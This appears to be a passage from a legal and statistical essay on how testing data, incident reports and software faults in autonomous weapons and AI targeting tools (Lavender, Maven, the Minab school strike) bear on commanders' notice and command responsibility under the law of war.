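Suppose that a munition wrongly attacks a fixed but unknown share p of the civilian trucks it meets. The chance that it leaves one truck alone is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that it leaves n trucks alone is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a record would take surprising luck. Statisticians usually call luck surprising if its probability is below 5%, so the testers set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p. The answer is the 95% upper limit on the error rate:

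p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When the number of clean trials, n, is large, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000.

The actual error rate could be well below the upper limit, or even zero. A test in which the munition attacked none of 100 trucks therefore does not give a commander notice of a danger. But it offers limited reassurance, because a munition that attacks 2% of trucks would still pass that test about 13% of the time.

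Live trials of real munitions are often much smaller. In October 2025 the German armed forces secretly compared loitering munitions at Munster. United24 Media reported leaked results in which the HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, hit its target in all 17 launches. By the formula, its miss rate could still have been as high as 16%. US soldiers later tried the same munition in Lithuania, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) reports two near misses in 17 engagements, or 12%, which is within the range the German result allows. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* mentions electronic warfare during the exercise, so jamming may also have made the Lithuanian trial harder. These figures count hits and misses, so they do not show how often the munition would attack a civilian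 vehicle.

A few failures can be enough to alarm a commander, but testers need many more trials to show that a weapon is reliable. The Virtus, a munition from the rival company Stark, missed twice at Munster and, according to The Jerusalem Post, twice more in Kenya within days. A weapon with a miss rate below 47% would have less than a 5% chance of missing four times in four attempts. Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, later spoke publicly of a hit rate above 90%. To establish that with 95% confidence, testers would need at least 29 launches, all of them hits.

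### Three thousand trials in thirty conditions

If testers run 3,000 clean trials in a single set of conditions, the upper limit on the error rate in those conditions is about 0.1%. If they instead divide the trials evenly among 30 conditions, such as dusk, snow and dust, the limit on the average error rate is still about 0.1%, but the limit for each condition is about 3%, because each gets only 100 trials. For example, a munition that attacks 3% of trucks in snow and none in any other condition has an average error rate of 0.1%, and it would pass all 100 snow trials nearly 5% of the time. A commander about to launch in snow needs the figure for snow. To bring the limit down to 0.1% in every condition, the testers would need about 90,000 clean trials.

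The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so they have to assume that untested conditions resemble tested ones. For an artillery shell, a physical model supports that assumption. The guidebook warns that a learned component may have no such model and may rely on an accidental cue, such as a shade of red.

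The guidebook recommends running large batches of cheap trials first, then using the expensive ones where the result is hard to predict, since testers learn little from a test that the software is certain to pass or fail. This is a good way to find faults, but it can make the overall failure rate misleading. If a munition fails 10% of trials that the testers chose for their difficulty, its failure rate in ordinary traffic may be much lower. The commander needs to know how the testers chose the trials as well as how many the munition failed.

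### Two assumptions that war breaks

The formula assumes independent trials. A camera can take 3,000 pictures of 30 trucks in an afternoon, but software that classifies a truck correctly in one picture will probably classify the same truck correctly in the next. In the worst case the testers have effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%. Errors cluster in war too, for example when an aid convoy consists entirely of a truck model that the software always mistakes for armour. The commander could not have learned of that danger from error-free tests on other models.

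The formula also holds only if the test conditions represent the conditions of use. Suppose the munition has passed 3,000 trucks without error, but 2% of the vehicles in its search area are of a kind the testers never tried. It might attack all of them. The upper limit on its overall error rate is then about 2.1%, some twenty times the limit calculated from the test, and more trials with the vehicles already tested would hardly lower it.

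War quickly produces unfamiliar vehicles, as families flee with mattresses and stoves on their car roofs, drivers bolt steel plates to delivery vans, and the enemy disguises its armour. For this reason, the legal scholar Marta Bo argues in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accuracy rate from one sample of data will not necessarily show how the same model performs in new circumstances. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, test results are only a snapshot if the weapon keeps learning in use.

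A commander can partly check how representative a test was. If the test report lists the vehicles the testers used, a staff officer can compare the list with drone pictures of traffic in the search area. This requires no programming knowledge, and a large mismatch would be a good reason to ask the testers for more trials.

### The same munition on two roads

Even an accurate error rate from representative tests does not tell the commander how many of the munition's targets will be civilian. Consider a munition that detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones as military. It meets 1,000 vehicles on each of two roads:

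| | Road at the front | Road behind the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 990 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 475 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 5 | 9.9 |
| Civilian share of flagged vehicles | 1% | 51% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 97% | 99% |

On the road behind the front, the same munition still wrongly flags only 1% of civilian vehicles, but these so outnumber real targets that about half of its targets are civilian. If it wrongly flagged 4% of civilian vehicles, as the munition in the test report about trucks at dusk did, about four in five of its targets on that road would be civilian.

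The usual summary figures can hide this. The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, recall and precision. Accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the software classifies correctly, is higher on the road behind the front, even though about half the targets there are civilian. Recall, the share of military vehicles that the software detects, is 95% on both roads. Precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are military, is 99% at the front but only 49% behind it, so a precision figure from a test range applies only to places with a similar mix of traffic. If the testers used as many tanks as trucks, the figure could badly mislead a commander who sends the munition somewhere with few tanks.

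Notice therefore depends on knowing the place as well as the weapon. Suppose the commander has read about the 1% error rate and has used the munition at the front for a month. The enemy then withdraws, and an intelligence summary reports that nearly all the remaining traffic is civilian. The test report and the summary are alarming only when read together, and the commander may be the only person who has both.

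Developers can reduce false alarms by making the software demand a closer match before it attacks, but it will then miss more real targets. Bo thinks avoiding missed targets is arguably as important as avoiding false alarms, because the law of war balances military necessity against humanity. If the developers could keep the detection rate at 95% and wanted only a tenth of the vehicles it attacked on the road behind the front to be civilian, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.11%. To establish this rate with 95% confidence, they would need about 2,800 trials without a false alarm, using civilian vehicles like those on that road.

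### Tests with and without an answer key

Testers can measure how well a system distinguishes military from civilian objects because they know what they placed on the range. If they park a tank and a truck there, they can count how often the software confuses them. This works best for objects that are military by nature. It works less well for a bus that is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers. The testers know who is on board, but the bus may look the same to the munition's camera either way, and better training on pictures of buses would not help. A high score on vehicles is also weak evidence that a system can recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting. Bo reports that many states acknowledge the difficulty of training a system to do this.

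Proportionality is harder to score. Testers can compare a system's estimate of the number of civilians near a target with the actual number, but there is no agreed unit for military advantage and no agreed way to weigh it against civilian deaths. Often there is also no known right answer. Suppose testers show twenty experienced officers the same scene, and twelve would attack. A system that attacks agrees with the majority, but this does not show that the attack would be lawful. Bo argues that complying with both rules takes contextual and evaluative judgement, which is more than recognising and classifying objects.

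Testers could still use clear cases, such as the abandoned personnel carrier with a dozen civilians beside it. A system that attacks there has failed, even though nobody can say exactly where the limit lies. So testing could give a commander notice of gross failures of proportionality, but it could not show that the system judges close cases well.

Developers could also replace the judgement with a measurable rule, for example that the munition must not attack if it detects more than two people within 30 metres of the target. Testers can then measure how often the munition follows the rule. A score of 99% would mean that it nearly always does, not that 99% of its attacks are proportionate. The rule might permit an attack that kills two people for almost no advantage, or forbid one that would save a company of soldiers.

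### How armed forces test these weapons

The Pentagon's 2024 manual deals with some of these problems. Developers who can see the test images may adjust the software until it passes, so the manual requires a separate set of test data that developers never see and that does not overlap with the training data. This set must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Testers must also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was designed for. This is close to testing what a commander could foresee. After deployment, testers must watch for changes in the system's input data. The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), because procedures for testing them are not mature.

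These rules are demanding, but official audits suggest that American weapon testing in general often falls short. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, judged the testing adequate in 16 of the 26 system evaluations in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons included too little data, unrealistic conditions, poor simulations, and test versions that differed from those in service. Most of these systems are not autonomous weapons, so the figures do not show how well the Pentagon tests autonomy. But autonomous weapons need more trials in more conditions than most other weapons, so the same shortcomings would probably affect them more.

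Armed forces also field weapons before testing is complete. LRASM is an American anti-ship missile that can operate partly on its own. In an early test that Air & Space Forces Magazine described, a bomber sent the missile updates in flight. The missile then switched to autonomous guidance and found, verified and hit a ship-like target. The US Navy decided to field an improved version in the 2023 fiscal year after what DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* calls a "quick reaction assessment". Production delays then postponed the full operational tests. The missile was still undergoing them in June 2026, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026). A commander who used it in those years would have had to rely on incomplete test results.

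The AARGM-ER, a missile that homes in on enemy radars, had only three test shots in the 2025 fiscal year, and FlightGlobal reports that one succeeded. The Navy planned to declare it ready for initial use before the main operational tests. Two failures in three shots raise concern about the missile's reliability, but three shots are far too few to estimate how often it would choose the wrong radar.

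There are also fewer people to check the testing. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. Its authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress. The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly because it merged some entries on its list. Staff told GAO that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. A commander could not learn of such shortfalls from test reports.

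### What simulation adds

Testers can use simulation to supplement the limited number of live trials. DOT&E says that live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", and the Pentagon's guidebook describes simulations that could run a system's software through trillions of scenarios, faster than real time. Testers can also simulate scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running across a road during an attack.

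The upper limit still applies, but only to the simulated world. A million clean runs put the limit at about three errors in a million for vehicles as the programmers modeled them. If they modeled no cars with mattresses on the roof, the limit does not cover them. The guidebook therefore treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against replacing one with the other. Methods that cover many situations simplify them, while the most realistic tests are slow and expensive.

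Testers can check a simulation by running the same trials live and comparing the results, but they do not always have the data. DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy in the 2025 fiscal year because the programmes lacked the resources for such checks. It also found that the Navy had made limited progress in collecting the data for the AARGM-ER, partly because problems during live tests meant that they produced little or none. The American defence think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that even good technical measures of software may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

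As a source of notice to commanders, simulation is most useful when it reveals a fault. If a simulated munition keeps attacking ambulances, the simulation may be flawed, but the result still warrants a live test.

Governments disagreed about simulation at the GGE's session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the group's text to specify realistic simulations, and Ukraine argued that the simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom questioned whether simulations were always necessary, since other methods might establish how a weapon will perform. This doubt is reasonable for a simple weapon in a narrow setting, but less so for a munition that searches roads full of civilians.

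### What error rate would be alarming

The law sets no numerical threshold for notice, and states have not agreed on an error rate that would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. Bo asks whether 50%, or perhaps 70%, would be enough, and finds no clear answer. A commander would have reason for alarm at far lower rates.

No single rate could serve as the threshold, because the danger grows with the number of civilian vehicles the weapon meets. For a munition that can strike only once, the most useful figure is the chance that its strike will hit civilians. In the example, this chance was about 1% on one road and about 51% on the other, assuming the munition meets vehicles in random order and strikes the first one it flags. A 51% chance is plainly alarming. Even at 1%, which may seem tolerable for a single launch, a commander who launches fifty such munitions at the front has about a 40%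 chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons should misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do. In reply, Bo calls this superior accuracy dubious and points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends comparing autonomous systems with human performance standards, but acknowledges that relevant standards may not exist. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence whether a 1% error rate is better or worse than that of the soldiers the munition would replace.

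The few figures from combat are hard to use. Patriot's errors in 2003 amounted to 18% of its own engagements, but only about 0.005% of coalition sorties. A comparison between people and machines means little unless errors are counted the same way for both. Patriot is also hard to place in such a comparison because its crews and the machine both contributed to its errors.

Bo argues that human and machine errors are becoming harder to separate because people increasingly approve targets that software proposes. Bo quotes a press report in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each person whom Israel's Lavender software had marked as a target, mainly to check that the person was male. An error rate for those approvals would mostly measure the software's errors. Bo also notes that, in medicine, people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from humans.

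An army could compare gun crews fairly with the munition's software on a test range by giving both the same scenes and the same few seconds to decide. Crews would probably do better there than in combat, and comparing error rates would still leave out the number of vehicles assessed. A crew that sees 20 civilian vehicles in a day and wrongly fires on 5% of them fires on one, while fifty munitions that scan 1,000 civilian vehicles between them and wrongly flag only 1% flag ten.

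## What one failure reveals about other weapons and other kinds of failure

Suppose a loitering munition attacks a civilian bus and the incident report reaches every headquarters that uses the same model. Human Rights Watch left open whether such a report gives notice about that weapon only or about "all robots of its make, model, and/or programming". If the settings are fixed, the programming matters most. Two munitions with the same software will normally classify the same image the same way, so if one attacked the bus because of how it looked, the other would have attacked it too.

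Soldiers have less in common. A platoon shares its training, orders and leader, so past offences by a particular group can put its commander on notice. But one soldier may shoot a prisoner for reasons that nobody else in the platoon shares.

### One munition and its copies

One incident can change the estimated risk for a whole fleet of munitions. Suppose engineers thought it 90% likely that the software would attack one in a thousand of the buses it met, and 10% likely that an undiscovered fault would make it attack one in ten. The first munition in service then attacks the first bus it meets. Before the incident, the chance that the software was faulty and would attack that bus was 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance that it was sound and would attack was 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.09%. The fault is therefore now about 92% likely. Because every munition runs the same software, the estimated chance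 that any other one attacks the next bus it meets rises from about 1% to about 9%.

By contrast, if one soldier in ten in a company were dangerous, each for personal reasons, identifying one of them would leave the estimate for each of the others at about 10%. In most real companies, the risk is partly shared, because a brutal captain or a bad order can affect everyone.

The estimate for the munitions also depends on how many buses they had already encountered. If the munitions had left 999 buses alone before attacking one, that single attack is about what the engineers expected from sound software, and the engineers can practically rule out a fault that affects one bus in ten. A report that omits the number of encounters still warrants an inquiry, but it does not show how large the danger is.

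Under the law of notice, one weapon's failure can count as information about another. In *Bagilishema*, the Rwanda tribunal's judges required information about the accused's own subordinates, so a massacre by another brigade would not ordinarily be enough. But a software failure in another brigade's munition is also information about the commander's own munitions if they run the same software. The same reasoning can extend to a different manufacturer's weapon if both companies built on the same image recogniser or trained their software on the same photographs.

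### Where copies differ

Investigators first have to establish that the software was at fault, because a cracked lens or a damaged memory chip would affect only one munition. If the munition transmitted its last pictures, engineers can run them through another copy of the software. If that copy also labels the bus as armour, the whole fleet is suspect.

**Sensors** can make identical software behave differently. The truck carrying sheet metal scored 2 in the simplified recogniser, below the 2.9 needed for an attack. A camera that overstates engine heat by one point would raise the score to 3, and the munition would attack. Munitions with accurate cameras would not attack the same truck, but investigators might well blame the software.

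**Local data** can matter just as much, because an army may load different maps, target profiles or lists of protected sites in each region. If a munition attacked a bus because someone had loaded the profile of a bus-sized missile launcher, the attack is weak evidence about how a copy loaded only with a tank profile would behave.

Copies of a weapon that keep learning in use come to behave differently, as Scherer argued. After two copies have learned separately for months, a failure by one is weaker evidence about the other, although both may still have a fault they started with. If the copies share what they learn, a mistake that one learns can spread to all of them.

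A commander therefore needs to know the weapon's software version, sensor and local data, as well as its model. A commander who does not know whether these match those of the weapon that failed should ask, which is consistent with the low threshold for an inquiry. Not knowing the version number would be an odd reason to assume that the fault is somewhere else.

### How long notice lasts after a patch

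The tribunals set no time limit on notice. Since notice is a reason to make inquiries, it should last until the commander gets an adequate answer. A promise of better bus recognition in a release note is not an adequate answer, because it only describes what the developers were trying to achieve.

Testers need many trials to tell whether a patch has worked. Software that wrongly attacks 4% of trucks at dusk would pass 50 independent trials without an error about 13% of the time, so 50 clean trials after a patch are weak evidence that it worked. It takes 74 trials to bring that chance below 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is now below 0.4%, testers need about 750 clean trials. The trials should include trucks that the developers did not use to make the patch, since retraining on the one truck model in the incident report may fix the error only for that model.

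A patch can also introduce new errors, so a weapon that made no errors in snow before the patch may make some after it. Developers can check for this by rerunning all the old test images on the new version, and the commander should ask whether they did.

Armies may also store patched and unpatched munitions together. If the operator cannot tell which version is in a launch tube, the commander has no good reason to treat the fault as fixed. The same is true if engineers go back to the old version because the new one misses too many tanks.

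Another attack on a bus after the patch would be especially alarming because it would suggest that the patch had failed. A commander who knows that one patch failed has more reason to demand evidence before relying on the next. In *Strugar*, the judges similarly took into account that earlier orders against shelling the Old Town had failed.

### From a wrong target to a wrong estimate of harm

Human Rights Watch also asked whether a failure of distinction gives notice of failures of proportionality. The answer depends on which components the two tasks share. Suppose the munition follows a rule against attacking when more than two civilians are within the blast radius. It might work like this:

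1. A camera records the scene.
2. Software finds the vehicles and people in the picture.
3. A classifier labels each one as military or civilian.
4. If there is a military target, the software works out how far the blast would reach and counts the civilians within that distance.
5. The munition attacks if the count is within the limit.

A fault in any of the first three steps can cause a misidentification. The estimate of civilian harm depends on those steps and also on the blast calculation and the count.

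A classifier that labels anyone carrying a long object as a fighter can cause both failures. The munition might attack a farmer with a spade. It might also correctly identify an enemy personnel carrier but label a dozen farmers with spades beside it as fighters, count no civilians and attack.

A vehicle classifier that mistakes sheet metal for armour may cause only misidentifications. The munition attacks a civilian truck, but when it finds a real armoured carrier, its software can still count the farmers nearby and hold fire. If the army instead fits a larger warhead and nobody updates the blast radius in the software, the munition can identify every target correctly but fail to count some of the civilians the blast will kill.

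| What the commander knows | Notice of attacks on misidentified civilians | Notice of excessive harm near real targets |
|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes sheet metal for armour | Yes | No |
| The software mistakes people with tools for fighters | Yes | Yes, if the commander knows that the count uses the same labels |
| The software uses the old blast radius | No | Yes |

*Krnojelac* supports these answers only by analogy. It concerned a graver crime that included a lesser one, whereas a disproportionate attack is not a graver form of misidentification, because its target is lawful. Still, the commander needs some information about what makes a disproportionate attack different, namely that the weapon may underestimate civilian harm.

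Incident reports may not identify the faulty component. A commander who reads only that a munition killed a farmer carrying a spade does not know whether the weapon also miscounts bystanders. But the killing already calls for an inquiry, and a competent investigator would ask what else the faulty component does. Scherer's requirement of information about "that type" of violation might excuse a commander who never asked, which seems too lenient when the same classifier identifies targets and counts bystanders.

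### Lavender

People approved the strikes in which Israel's Lavender software and the American system in the 2026 war on Iran were used, so neither was an autonomous weapon. The cases are still useful here because many targeting decisions relied on the same software or records, which meant one fault could recur many times.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak marked about 37,000 of them. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, staff checked several hundred of those marked by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then approved wide use of the list, knowing that about one in ten marks was wrong.

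If the error rate was right for the whole list, the software had wrongly marked some 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The officers described errors that followed patterns. Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Finding one civil defence worker wrongly listed was therefore a reason to check the other civil defence workers on the list.

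The officers also said that the number of people marked depended on the score at which the army treated someone as a militant. Lowering that score could change the error rate as much as a software patch could, and the earlier check would then no longer apply to the list.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. This contradicts Bo's source, which describes 20-second checks of a target's sex. Such checks would not catch a male civil defence worker misidentified as a militant. If the officers' account is accurate, whoever received the sample result had ample notice of misidentification by late October 2023.

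The 10% figure did not measure how many bystanders a strike would kill. The officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. They also described software that estimated how many people were in a house by reducing its usual number of residents in proportion to how much of the neighbourhood had evacuated. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten counted as five, even if all ten had stayed. An officer could correct every wrong name on the Lavender list without discovering this fault.

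Later reporting supported parts of this account. In December 2024, a New York Times investigation described an order that let officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike, and a crude model that estimated civilian numbers from phone use in the surrounding area. The army acknowledged changing its rules but maintained that it followed the law. In August 2025, the Guardian and the two Israeli outlets reported that a classified army database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead in May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. The army disputed these figures, which suggest that most of the dead were civilians. They can't be used to confirm or refute the 10%, because they include bystanders and people killed in strikes unrelated to Lavender.

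### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible.

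The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. According to Just Security, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and had bright paint and playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as a military target. As with the Patriot faults, someone had known about the danger for years. An American analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.

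Other warnings were more obvious. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three unnamed sources, that senior officials ignored alerts in the military's targeting platform to verify old intelligence, for "expediency". *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), from China's Xinhua news agency, gives more detail from the same report. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the records of those that seemed most threatening, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Some of the remaining records were ten years old. US Central Command, which directed the campaign, did not respond to The New Arab's questions.

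The analyst's note was the more specific warning, but it could not give notice to commanders who never received it. The alerts did not identify the school, but if CNN's sources are right, the officers who approved the strikes had them. That would probably be enough under *Strugar*, because the alerts expressly called for further inquiry. The officers might answer that so many records carried alerts that an alert was weak evidence about any particular building. That answer would be stronger if checking had been difficult, but commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed the school's colourful walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

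Having notice would not by itself make these officers guilty of a war crime. They approved the strikes themselves, so a prosecutor would probably look first at direct responsibility. An honest mistake about the target usually rules that out, but such a mistake can still be careless. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

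How much AI contributed to the Iran school strike remains disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who build target lists, and its sources thought AI would be unlikely to miss the changes in the satellite images. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compared the strike with mistaken American attacks in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021.

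In September 2026, however, press reports said Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes. According to 凤凰网, some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's Maven targeting software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. These accounts are compatible, because people could have left the record out of date while others assumed the software would catch it. Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. It is unclear whether the school was one of them.

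People already knew about a different weakness in Maven. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Anyone who read those figures had notice that Maven might mistake one object for another, but could not tell from them whether it would detect that a record was ten years old.

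The outdated record could cause both kinds of failure at once. It marked a school as a military target, and anyone who used it to estimate civilian harm would have expected no children there. Many other targets came from the same database, so once the military knew what had gone wrong at Minab, it had reason to suspect every record that nobody had updated.

CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that within a week, the military had initial assessments indicating American responsibility, and evidence of outdated intelligence was already emerging. According to O'Connor, the campaign had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. Anyone who knew the likely cause and was still approving strikes had reason to ask how old the intelligence on other targets was.

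It is less clear how many of those people knew. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so only a handful of officers could read it while others were still launching strikes. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the usual detailed review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and had taken longer because the failures went back years.

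Under the ICTY's test, restricting the findings could have kept some commanders from having notice of the details. But they could have learned of the basic problem from The New York Times (2026), which reported the preliminary findings on 11 March. The Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings by 26 November.

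## Whether a weapon can be a commander's subordinate

Command responsibility covers only crimes that a commander's subordinates commit. If a weapon cannot be a subordinate, or its strike is not a crime, a court could not convict a commander on this basis, even if the commander knew about the weapon's faults.

### The case for treating weapons as subordinates

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues in detail for extending the doctrine to programs that choose and attack targets in computer networks. Its example is Stuxnet, a worm that found particular Siemens controllers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The worm made the centrifuges spin too fast for too long while sending the plant's staff false readings. The plant had no internet connection, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it once it was inside.

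Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander relates to an autonomous weapon much as to a soldier. Commanders limit the decisions soldiers make through orders, training and supervision, and limit a weapon's decisions through technical means such as programming and monitoring. The ICC's trial judges in *Bemba* listed signs of effective control, including the power to issue orders, ensure that forces follow them, and send forces into battle or withdraw them. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of the signs fit an autonomous weapon.

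Whether a commander has effective control would then depend on the weapon. Control is clearest if the commander can watch the weapon in real time and abort its mission. It is doubtful if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene or works inside a closed network, and absent if the weapon pursues a goal outside its orders. By this test, a commander has effective control of a loitering munition with a data link and an abort button until shortly before it hits. For a munition with no link, control is clear only up to the launch. Buchan and Tsagourias hold that the duty of control continues after launch, but a commander who cannot reach the munition cannot fulfil that duty.

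They apply the Rome Statute's "should have known" test to the commander's knowledge and do not accept a lack of technical expertise as an excuse. A commander should have known of the danger if, for example, the weapon misidentified a civilian network in training, a security company reported a defect, or the commander failed to install an available upgrade that would have made the weapon better at recognising civilian networks. But they accept that nobody can reasonably expect a commander to foresee every situation a highly autonomous weapon might meet.

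The duty to prevent crimes would require commanders to ensure that engineers have tested the weapon, to limit where and for how long it operates, and to understand it well enough to intervene. They would not have to check every line of code. After an unlawful attack, they would have to get the fault fixed or withdraw the weapon. Commanders cannot court-martial a program, so Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the *Bemba* trial judges' broad definition of "repress", which includes "restrain".

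The Rome Statute also requires that the crime occurred as a result of the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Judges in *Bemba* disagreed about what this means. The trial judges thought it was enough if the crimes would not have happened but for the failure, though one of them wrote separately of a "high probability". Two appeal judges thought no causal link was necessary. The ICTY did not require one either, according to a digest by the Case Matrix Network. Buchan and Tsagourias treat causation as part of effective control, so in their view a commander who detects a fault in the code and doesn't correct it is sufficiently linked to any crimes that follow.

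That conclusion seems hasty. A commander might ignore a fault that appears only in snow, and the munition might then hit a truck in July for some other reason. But causation is often easier to test for software than for soldiers, because engineers may be able to run the munition's last images through a corrected version of its software.

### Control over a tool and control over a person

In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) rejects the analogy with soldiers. Being able to replace, withdraw or restrict a weapon does not make it a subordinate, since an army can do this with any weapon it owns, such as a howitzer. Other signs on the *Bemba* list, such as promotion, discipline and shared ideology, make sense only for people. A machine also lacks the common sense and basic morality that military training assumes in soldiers, and it cannot be deterred by the threat of punishment, which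 can deter soldiers when training fails.

Buchan and Tsagourias could answer that a howitzer does not choose its targets. But the independence that makes a weapon resemble a subordinate also tends to weaken the commander's control over it. Ford argues in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* that a sufficiently autonomous system might not obey, and that deploying it would sever the relationship between superior and subordinate. At best, the extension would cover only weapons independent enough to resemble soldiers but still under a commander's effective control.

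Ford also considers whether a "thing" can be a subordinate, since dictionaries allow it and the tribunals have accepted proof of the perpetrators' unit in place of their names. The tribunals' practice gives this idea little support, because a unit consists of people and the prosecution must still show that some of them committed crimes. Ford accepts that a machine is not a subordinate within the meaning of the Geneva Conventions or their protocols.

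Spadaro's argument about punishment is less convincing. A commander cannot discipline a machine or refer it to a prosecutor, so Spadaro concludes that the commander lacks effective control, which the courts define as the material ability to carry out a superior's duties. But the usual definition is the ability to prevent *or* punish crimes, and a commander can prevent a munition's attack by not launching it. Nobody can punish a soldier who dies in a suicide attack on civilians either, but a superior who knew of the plan could still be guilty of failing to prevent it.

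To avoid the problem of punishment, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that targeting software such as Lavender be treated as a "digital subordinate" that commanders must train and monitor, while any discipline falls on the people behind it. Under their proposal, developers and procurement officers could also count as commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias would exclude developers and manufacturers, and include a programmer from outside the chain of command only in exceptional cases of joint control.

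Scharf and Bazzy concede that AI has no agency or intent. They also write about systems whose recommendations people approve, so a court could already examine a human subordinate's conduct. It is unclear what a digital subordinate adds, except perhaps a reminder that commanders should supervise the software.

### Changing the "should have known" standard

Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think the "should have known" standard becomes "impossible for a commander to meet" when AI systems carry out tasks across a mission. They propose a standard of "reasonability", which would require armed forces to teach officers where, when and at what risk they may use each system. This training would have to be widespread enough for other officers to judge whether a colleague had acted reasonably. Responsibility would also move towards procurement. If a violation by an approved weapon was objectively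 foreseeable, the officials who reviewed it would face criminal liability, "and not the commander".

This could help when a test report never leaves the procurement office, because Jenks and Roff would hold the officials there liable for approving a munition if they could foresee that it would attack trucks. However, this would require a new basis for criminal liability, because command responsibility does not cover those officials.

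The case for never holding the commander liable seems weaker. In the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, Jenks imagines a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. Their commander knows about both mistakes but sends both aircraft out again, and they continue to hit the wrong buildings. Jenks writes that the commander becomes criminally liable after failing to intervene when able to, if the commander knew or should have known that using either system would violate the law. The commander could clearly have avoided this liability by grounding both aircraft after the first mistakes.

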